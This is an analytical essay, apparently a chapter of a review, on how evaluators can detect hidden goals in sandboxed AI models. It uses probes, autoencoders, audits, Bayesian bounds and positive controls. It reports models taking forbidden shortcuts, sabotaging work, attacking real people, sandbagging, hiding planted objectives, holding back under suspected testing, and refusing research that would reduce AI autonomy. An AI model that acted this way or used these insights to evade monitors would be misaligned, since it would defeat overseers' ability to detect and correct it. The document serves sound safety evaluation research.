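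A small follow-up to Instrumental Choices tested three changes on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts and a blocked official route. Without any of the changes, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the policy for the task in the prompt. The third change gave the models an approved way to record that they were stuck, which counted as completing the task. They again took the shortcut in 4 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. The shortcut was still available in those 14 runs, so some of the original behaviour came from having no acceptable way to stop.

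A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may hold back, or it may think the whole situation is fake and do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved.

In Instrumental Choices, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models clearly mentioned being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and took no shortcut in ten of those. Models may have suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 6 shortcuts when told that someone was watching and 4 in the baseline, so observation had little visible effect, but the baseline left few shortcuts to prevent. Models took 37 shortcuts when the official route was blocked, so combining that condition with observation would test restraint better, but none of the eight variants does so.

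Test awareness is a bigger problem for the AISI results. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but also suspected an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is genuine. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, which makes its high attack rate harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real target, because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

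Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Models sometimes also say this outside tests. Mythos 5, for example, described the real people it was attacking in July as "personas".

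## Looking for goals in a model's internal states

Written reasoning can reveal differences between models that behave alike, as it did with Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, but it is becoming a less complete record. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which models acted on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. An evaluator who has a model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

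A sandbox restricts a model's actions without restricting its internal computation. A hungry mouse's brain presumably still responds to the cheese when the mouse is on the treadmill. Similarly, a goal that doesn't show in a sandboxed model's behaviour could still leave traces in its activations. It is difficult to find those traces and show that they come from a goal.

### Probing an agent that knows its goal

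The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from activations. Suppose researchers record a mouse's brain activity many times, with the cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They label each recording with the side, train a classifier on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If it does much better than chance, the recordings contain information about where the cheese is. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they only add up the activations with fixed weights. More flexible probes can find information in more complicated forms, but they may also compute things that the brain itself has not worked out. For example, a classifier powerful enough to solve mazes could work out the route from the brain activity of a mouse that had memorised only the walls.

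Arghal and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b in a study for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The prompt showed the model a whole grid as text and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes. They made ten random grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

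The agent chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Accuracy fell with each increase in wall density, from 100 per cent with no walls to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Reflecting a grid, rotating it by 90 degrees or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as usually moving right.

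In other grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The 3,000 main runs could not have revealed this tendency because their grids had no keys.

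The main probe used activations from just before the model began to reason, along with a square's coordinates, to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It had no category for keys, so it couldn't have revealed the agent's interest in them either. Other probes tested for information about the distance to the goal and the agent's next moves.

| Information | What the probes recovered |
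|---|---|
| Contents of a square | About 70% correct, and 75.7% at best; a linear probe managed 39.1% on the same grids |
| Position of the agent and the goal | Within two steps on average |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by about three steps on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct before reasoning, 66.5% after (chance: 25%) |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% before reasoning (chance: 0.1%) |

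The last figure is less impressive than it looks because moves in a grid often repeat, so a probe that had only learned to predict several steps in the same direction would also beat 0.1 per cent. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode, but the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. An evaluator who examines a model only when it acts may therefore miss information that was there earlier.

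### A mistaken map or a missing goal

An agent might step away from the goal because it doesn't care about it or because it has misjudged where it is, and a score based on behaviour doesn't separate these causes. Capability-conditioned scoring addresses this with separate tests of the agent's abilities. Arghal and colleagues instead used the decoded map, and worked out which move would have been best if the map had been correct. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the decoded map, compared with 37 per cent in full mazes.

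This suggests that accuracy alone underestimates how consistently the agent pursued its goal. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would look optimal even on a map with random errors. Slightly more of the agent's moves were also optimal on the real grid (86.9 per cent) than on the decoded one (82.5 per cent).

The study doesn't test whether probes can find a goal that can't be seen in behaviour, because the prompt stated the agent's goal and the agent was free to pursue it. The probes also recovered the goal square's location but not whether the agent wanted to reach it, so they might give the same result for an agent instructed to avoid that square.

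### Detecting agency in general

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself from activations, extending their work on policies in small artificial worlds. They reasoned that an agent that seldom gets a reward has to look further ahead than one rewarded at every step. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations. When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the models correctly by how many tokens had received feedback.

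Training left traces that the classifier could recognise across datasets. These traces probably have little to do with goals, because predicting one random token takes no more foresight than predicting all of them. The one-token models also learned from far less feedback, which may be what the classifier detected.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look for a general property. They reject outward behaviour as sufficient evidence of agency, partly because a system without agency can mimic it and partly because circumstances can hide a system's agency. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even if its body can't carry out the intended actions.

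They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A class I system, such as a simple thermostat, responds directly to its input and has no memory. A class II system has a memory but always combines past and present inputs by the same rule. A class III system changes its rule in response to what it has done:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and then T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I_t is the input at time t, R_t is the response, T_t is the current rule, and G determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues argue that only class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are.

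The new rule depends on the system's response, not on what the response achieves. A treadmill therefore doesn't in itself change the mouse's class, though it reduces the mouse's MEG to zero. But the condition doesn't indicate which goal a system has. One of the paper's class III examples is an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity. The paper's demonstrations also detect memory and adaptation by comparing inputs with outputs, so they wouldn't work on a system with only one possible output. For a language model with frozen weights, the class depends on what counts as the rule, just as the result of the causal test depends on what counts as the policy.

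### Models trained to hide an objective

Researchers can plant a goal in a model and check whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams of auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. Training data is neither behaviour nor an internal state, so the result is weak evidence that activations alone would have been enough.

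Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Šekrst and Geld report that an AI auditor with an NLA identified the root cause of a planted objective without the training data, and that auditors with earlier internal tools had been unable to do so.

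NLAs can also recover information that a model can't or won't state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essays. They also report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an NLA description suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. This comes close to detecting a motive that is hidden in the model's behaviour.

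But a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In Šekrst and Geld's example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the second model to rebuild the activation, in which case training does nothing to make the other half true.

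### Comparing internal tools with conversation

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale, using an AI investigator instead of human teams. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Using only ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs.

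The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without reading the model's internal states. It used a second model to write many openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

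The comparison may understate how useful internal tools are for boxed systems, because these models hid their behaviour only by not admitting to it. A model that flatters everyone does so in any conversation, so tools that rely on conversation could find the behaviour there. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that audits without internal access succeeded more often on models that put their planted bias into words more often. Such audits would have much less evidence of a goal that a model can pursue only with internet access.

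Models that deliberately underperform are a closer comparison, since their behaviour conceals what they can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), behavioural tests were not enough to identify these models. Several internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Internal methods have done better at extracting simple secrets. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained to answer questions about activations outperformed other internal methods at recovering information that a model had learned not to reveal, such as a secret word.

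Success with planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that had helped in earlier audits, including NLAs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI predictor judged whether changes of this kind would alter a model's behaviour, and none of the tools made it more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where that part of the prompt did affect the behaviour.

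This is discouraging, because an evaluator of a boxed system also needs to predict how it would behave if something changed. But the changes here were to the wording of prompts, and nobody was looking for a hidden goal.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A model can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that probing can reveal information in a model without showing that the information affects the model's output. To check whether it does, researchers can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

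Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the agent's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, even though probes could decode the map from the same layers. Replacing them in all layers at once did change the move, but when the replacement covers the whole description of the grid, the intervention is much like showing the model a different grid.

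In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found an internal state that drives action. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. The combined output of 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text, represented the next job. When the researchers took this output from three tokens before the code for a job began and gave it to another run of the model, that run could describe the job more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same job in up to 96 per cent of cases.

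Preventing the 122 heads from reading the task barely affected the model's performance, which dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. The model evidently has several routes for the same information, so an evaluator who disables one component and sees no change can't conclude that the component had no role.

These goals were also in the prompt, and the model seems to keep going back to them. When the researchers changed what the 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted job about 94 per cent of the time. A goal learned in training has no passage in the prompt for the model to return to, so the model may represent it differently. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried their method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning to give risky financial advice. A user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, and before the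 model had written any of its reply, the method indicated that the model was about to recommend drastic action. But this is one of a few selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Probes still need behaviour somewhere

To train a probe to detect whether a model has the goal of copying itself to an outside server, an evaluator needs activations from a model that has the goal and from one that doesn't. The evaluator also has to know which is which, and the obvious way to find out is to watch both models where they can act, such as in a simulated network. An evaluator who plants the goal already knows which model has it, but the probe may then learn to detect side effects of the planting instead of the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, which could make models with planted goals easier to audit than models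 whose goals developed in ordinary training.

The probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the goal. Šekrst and Geld discuss this problem for NLA evidence that a model believes it is being tested. The evidence gets weaker when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but this would happen whether the internal state represented a belief about being tested or only how artificial the prompt looked.

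Despite these problems, internal evidence could help detect goals that a model can't act on. An evaluator might train a probe in a simulation where the model can pursue a goal, confirm that the probe predicts the model's behaviour there, and then use it in a sandbox where the model can't pursue that goal. This works only if the model represents the goal similarly in both settings.

### Which goal the probe has found

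Rajcic and Søgaard also apply their objection about vague goals to internal measures. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. If every player in the training data wants to win quickly, a probe can't separate the two goals. Adding players who would be happy with a slow win resolves only this ambiguity.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This counts against a universal goal detector that works from raw weights. It is less of a problem for a probe that reads one model's activations on known inputs, because that probe doesn't have to work on other models.

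Their last objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow would be searching for cheese without representing it as cheese. A probe for "yellow" would succeed even though a probe for "cheese" might find nothing. But finding "yellow" is more useful to someone deciding whether to let the mouse out, because they can then predict that it will also run towards a lemon.

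## What can be concluded when a restricted system shows no goal

Suppose an evaluator runs a sandboxed model for a month and never sees it try to copy itself to an outside server. The model may have no such goal. It may have the goal but no opportunity to pursue it, because the sandbox has no network connection. Or it may have had an opportunity and held back, because of its training or because it suspected it was being tested.

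The log looks the same in all three cases, so the evaluator has to change the conditions to tell them apart. The table gives the expected results when the network and server are simulated, so that no attempt can do harm.

| Condition | No such goal | Goal, but no opportunity so far | Goal, but holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | No attempt | No attempt | No attempt |
| A network that the model has noticed | No attempt | Attempt | No attempt |
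| The same network, and no reason to suspect a test | No attempt | Attempt | Attempt, if suspicion was the reason |
| The same network, but a copy would be useless to the model | No attempt | No attempt | No attempt |

The last condition separates a goal from mere exploration, because a model that tries every tool it finds would also make an attempt there. The third condition is the hardest to arrange, because an evaluator can't be sure what a model suspects. Even with every condition in place, a model trained to hold back would look the same as one with no goal. This matters less if the restraint lasts after release, but the evaluator has to check that separately.

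In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. Lack of opportunity is a poor explanation, but they warn that a model might sabotage the research only when "highly confident it would not be caught". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls finding out whether models will misbehave when they can a much harder scientific problem than measuring what they can do.

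Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, openly refused many of the tasks. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it secretly, so those runs add little evidence about sabotage. The refusals do show some of the models' preferences, since the models often objected to research that would reduce AI autonomy.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

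Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the model has a latent goal. A model with that goal would act on it during the test with probability 0.9, and a model without it never would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the goal after a clean result is:

P(goal | clean) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose the sandbox is so restrictive that a model with the goal would act with probability only 0.05. After the same clean result, the probability that the model has the goal is 0.19 / 0.99, or about 19 per cent. If the model can't act at all, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

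A clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by the probability that a model with the goal would have left a clean log. This probability is 0.1 in the first test and 0.95 in the second.

Strong evidence that a model lacks a goal is hard to get, because a goal shows only if several things all happen. Suppose a model has a goal and a route to it is open half the time. The model notices an open route 80 per cent of the time and acts on 25 per cent of the routes it notices, and the log records 90 per cent of those acts. The chance of seeing evidence of the goal is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.09, so seeing none lowers a 20 per cent estimate that the model has the goal only to 18.5 per cent. Perfect logging would raise that chance only to 0.10.

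Repetition can make up for a weak test if the runs are independent. Forty-five independent runs, each with a 0.05 chance of revealing the goal, are about as informative as one run with a 0.9 chance. But runs in the same sandbox share the same restrictions. If 0.05 is the chance that the evaluator left any route to the goal open, the 44 runs after the first add almost nothing. Repetition also adds almost nothing if the model recognises the sandbox and holds back every time.

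Restraint also changes which kind of goal-directed model remains likely. Suppose the initial 20 per cent is split equally between a model that would act on the goal with probability 0.9 and one that would recognise the test and never act. After a clean result, the probability of the first falls from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, while that of the second rises slightly, to 11.0 per cent. Repeating the same test would hardly lower the total, because nearly all the remaining probability is for the model that recognises the test.

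*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a general limit. If a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests may not be enough to identify its alignment. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that some hypotheses about the model make the same predictions in every tested situation but different predictions in others. The argument rules out certainty, but evidence can still change how likely each hypothesis is. Making a test harder to distinguish from ordinary use gives a restrained model less reason to behave differently in it.

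### What 168 clean opportunities rule out

Doctors have a similar problem when a new operation has not yet caused a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula usually called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in any of n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

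The 3 comes from finding the highest true rate p at which there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events. The chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n. For 168 opportunities, the limit is 3/168, or about 1.8 per cent.

This puts an upper limit on how often the model acts, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to have the goal. A model that took one opportunity in a hundred would still have an 18 per cent chance of taking none in 168 runs. The limit also applies only to opportunities like the ones in the test. Two models in Instrumental Choices took no shortcut in 168 runs each, and one of them, GPT-5.5, later attacked frequently in the replays of AISI's incident.

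Even 168 is too many runs to count in that case, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed 21 of each model's runs so that the shortcut was useless. The other 147 runs give an upper limit of about 2.0 per cent. Only 21 of those 147 had a blocked official route, the condition that produced the most shortcuts. The upper limit for those 21 runs is about 13 per cent. Each model repeated every task three times, so the runs are not fully independent and the true limits are higher.

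Blocked runs don't count as opportunities to pursue the goal. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and never sees it pursue the goal, but only 40 runs contain a working route to it. The 95 per cent upper limit on how often the model pursues the goal when it can is then about 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, instead of 0.3 per cent. If no run contains a working route, the results can't rule out any rate, even 100 per cent.

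How thoroughly an evaluator looks for signs of a goal matters as much as how many trials they run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, if a sandbox blocks file transfers, an evaluator who checks only whether files left it will find nothing, however often the model tried to send them.

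The rule can also make a safe system look risky. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it may overstate the frequency of unobserved side effects. For a model that would never act, the limit after 168 opportunities is still 1.8 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 opportunities without an act, and few evaluators could make that many realistic and varied.

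### Counting opportunities and attempts

An evaluator should report how many opportunities a model had to show a goal, as well as the number of runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, excludes audits in which the model never reached the decision point, the set-up was invalid, or the model showed awareness of being evaluated.

Leaving out runs with signs of test awareness reduces the sample and lets evaluators drop inconvenient runs unless they set the exclusion rules beforehand. It also doesn't remove runs in which the model suspected a test without mentioning it. Evaluators should still examine any violations in the discarded runs.

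A model can act on an opening only if it notices it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaving agents, makes "perceived opportunity" a separate ingredient of its scenarios. It sorts openings into seven broad categories because nobody could list every way an agent might misbehave. An evaluator could check whether a model noticed an opening by showing the same files to a separate copy of the model and asking what actions were available, since asking the original during the run would give away the test.

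The next step is to log attempts as well as effects. Reflection AI counts attempted violations along with completed ones. In a sandbox that blocks every effect, attempts are the only outward sign of a goal, although a model that knows about the block may not attempt anything.

Counting failed commands as evidence of a goal produces more false positives, since a failed command may be a mistake or an innocent check of what works. In AISI's sabotage tests, a language model acting as judge flagged a small share of runs. Souly and colleagues reviewed a sample of these by hand and found that every one was a false alarm, mostly because the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

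When a behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain sabotage, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. The evaluator then has about 210 flagged runs, and only one in 21 contains sabotage. Reading them all takes time, but discarding them unread would lose the 10 real cases.

### Matched pairs and suspicion of a test

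An evaluator can learn more by changing one option or incentive at a time and comparing otherwise identical runs. A well-chosen new environment can be more informative than many repetitions of an old one, as with the mazes for inferring rewards.

Souly and colleagues varied four factors in their scenarios: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone. The overall refusal rate stayed the same when the research would not change the tested model, but it fell considerably when the purpose was general research instead of safety research. This counts against self-protection as the main reason for the refusals, which a single set of scenarios could not have shown.

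Each added factor increases the number of runs needed, and tempting options can make a test easier to recognise. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished AISI's simulations from real use only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. Across all the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent of cases, respectively.

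Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulations can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but they argue that it is less of a problem if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use. This is fair for a model that will do such work, but less reassuring if the model later gets ordinary-looking tasks that contain the same opportunity.

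An evaluator can also provoke behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Souly and colleagues used a second model to run the scenarios and at first told it to look for misalignment. This model sometimes made harmless tasks worrying. It changed a task about improving a model's maths into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn, and some models refused. Matched pairs help here only if the evaluator treats both members the same way.

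### Positive controls

The Bayesian calculation depends on how often a model with the goal would have acted on it, which a clean log doesn't show. An evaluator can estimate this rate with a positive control, by running the same test on a model with a planted goal and checking whether the test detects that goal.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this for Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and compared them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, using the same settings as a real audit. A human auditor then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, without knowing how the researchers had trained them. The human auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability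 of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three. It usually flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of transcripts, because the benign models also behaved oddly at times. Without the control, nobody would have known that the overall scores could miss a saboteur.

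The experiment also shows that a test can miss a goal when it gives the model no opportunity to pursue it. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs behaved much like the benign models. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to tell them apart without relevant tasks. An evaluator who had tested only unrelated tasks could have found no sign of sabotage in a model that sabotages its developer.

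Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a clean result lowers a 20 per cent estimate only to about 14 per cent. The saboteurs were also easy cases, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing or to recognise tests.

A control can also stop a study that could not have given a meaningful answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Under its plan, the study would end unless a model known to be misaligned gave misaligned answers at least 15 per cent of the time. The model reached 24 per cent. A second check found no misaligned answers among 400 from a model without the narrow training, so the scoring was not simply marking the model's normal style as misaligned.

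When the system under test is restricted, the planted model, which was deliberately given the goal, has to run under the same restrictions. If the planted model's log also shows no sign of the goal, the absence of such signs in the tested system's log is no evidence that the system lacks the goal. The evaluator can then add simulated versions of the blocked options until the test detects the goal in the planted model, and run both models on that version of the test.

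Planting a goal has drawbacks. It requires creating a model with harmful tendencies and keeping it contained, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. It helps to use several planted models, such as the collection Sheshadri and colleagues built.

A control can also show that a test is weak. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's exercise with a deliberately misaligned model as confirmation that such a model could pass all the evaluations using fairly simple strategies. He still expects that Anthropic is right about the alignment of Mythos. These views are consistent because passing a test that a misaligned model could also pass barely changes an estimate of alignment based on other evidence.

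### Reporting "undetermined"

If the evaluator can't show that the test would have detected the goal, they should report the result as "undetermined". On a yes-or-no form, they would have to report "no goal found", which readers easily take to mean that there is no goal.

To tie results to the conditions that produced them, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that every claim must specify the sandbox, its boundary, the scenarios that ran, the means of measurement and the assumptions needed to extend the result to real use. The boundary specified must be the actual one, which may differ from the intended one. For example, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had internet access, and its first search for affected transcripts missed some.

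Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on each dimension that a claim depends on, such as how well the monitors capture what happened or how well results transfer to real use. The grades are absent, weak, moderate and strong. A claim gets the lowest grade among its necessary dimensions:

L(D) = min e(d)

Here D is the claim about deployment, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d. Taking the minimum means that strong evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another. A million clean runs with perfect logs don't support a claim about internet use if none of them included a real or simulated connection.

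One of their examples is an agent that performs well on simulated websites and tools. Even if the logs are complete and the runs repeatable, they grade the evidence that the agent is safe to use on real accounts as "absent" if nobody has tested whether permissions would contain it there. A narrower claim, that the agent completes tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox, may still be strong.

The framework also has a grade of "unclear" for insufficient public evidence. Singh and colleagues treat it as "absent" when deciding whether a claim has enough support, but record it separately. This distinction is also useful for hidden goals, because a lack of support for the claim that a model has no such goal is not support for the claim that it has one. The grades are not probabilities, and the authors warn that strong grades on every dimension don't guarantee that a claim is true.

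A developer can't tell from an "undetermined" result whether to release the model. If most results come back that way, people may start to ignore them. Evaluators could make their reports more useful by naming the missing opportunity or the failed control, so that the developer knows which test to run next or which permission to withhold in the meantime.

### Carrying results over to deployment

Anthropic's published risk reports rely on more than clean tests. The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on what to expect from earlier models and training, on the results of the alignment assessment, and on the model's inability to undermine that assessment. These roughly match the three parts of the Bayesian calculation: the starting estimate, the clean result and the chance that a goal would have shown. Anthropic correctly puts evaluation awareness and exercises with planted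 models in the third section.

In a 2026 post about its audits, Anthropic says the results apply to real use only if a similar situation is likely to arise in real use and the model behaves in the audit as it would outside it. The company chose its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but accepts that the model may still have known it was being evaluated and that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones.

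A good result for one model may also carry less weight as models gain more freedom. Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as apparently the company's best aligned so far, but also states that people use it more autonomously than its predecessors and that it is better at working around restrictions. A restriction that made an earlier model safe may therefore give less protection with a later one, even if its tendencies are better.

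### Low risk without knowing the goals

A developer doesn't always need to know a model's goals to use it safely. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control over AI. They recommend acting on things developers can change today: where they deploy a system, which affordances it has, and what it has permission to do with them. For example, a system that needs to read a social media site may not need permission to post there.

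Restricting a model can greatly reduce present risk without changing the evidence about its goals. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a harmful goal and, if it has the goal, a 90 per cent chance of acting on it when unrestricted. The chance of a harmful act is then 18 per cent. If restrictions cut the 90 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of a harmful act falls to 0.2 per cent, but the chance that the model has the goal is still 20 per cent. A clean record under those restrictions lowers that 20 per cent by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

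Safety ratings can blur this distinction. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Such a rating covers the harm a model might cause in actual use, so new uses or weaker safeguards can change it even if the model's goals stay the same.

Stix and colleagues expect restrictions to become harder to maintain. Restrictions make systems less useful, so companies and governments will have reasons to relax them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to relax them, or get past them on their own. They therefore recommend reviewing restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risks change. Giving a model a new tool is one such change, and the count of clean opportunities starts at zero for any goal that requires that tool.
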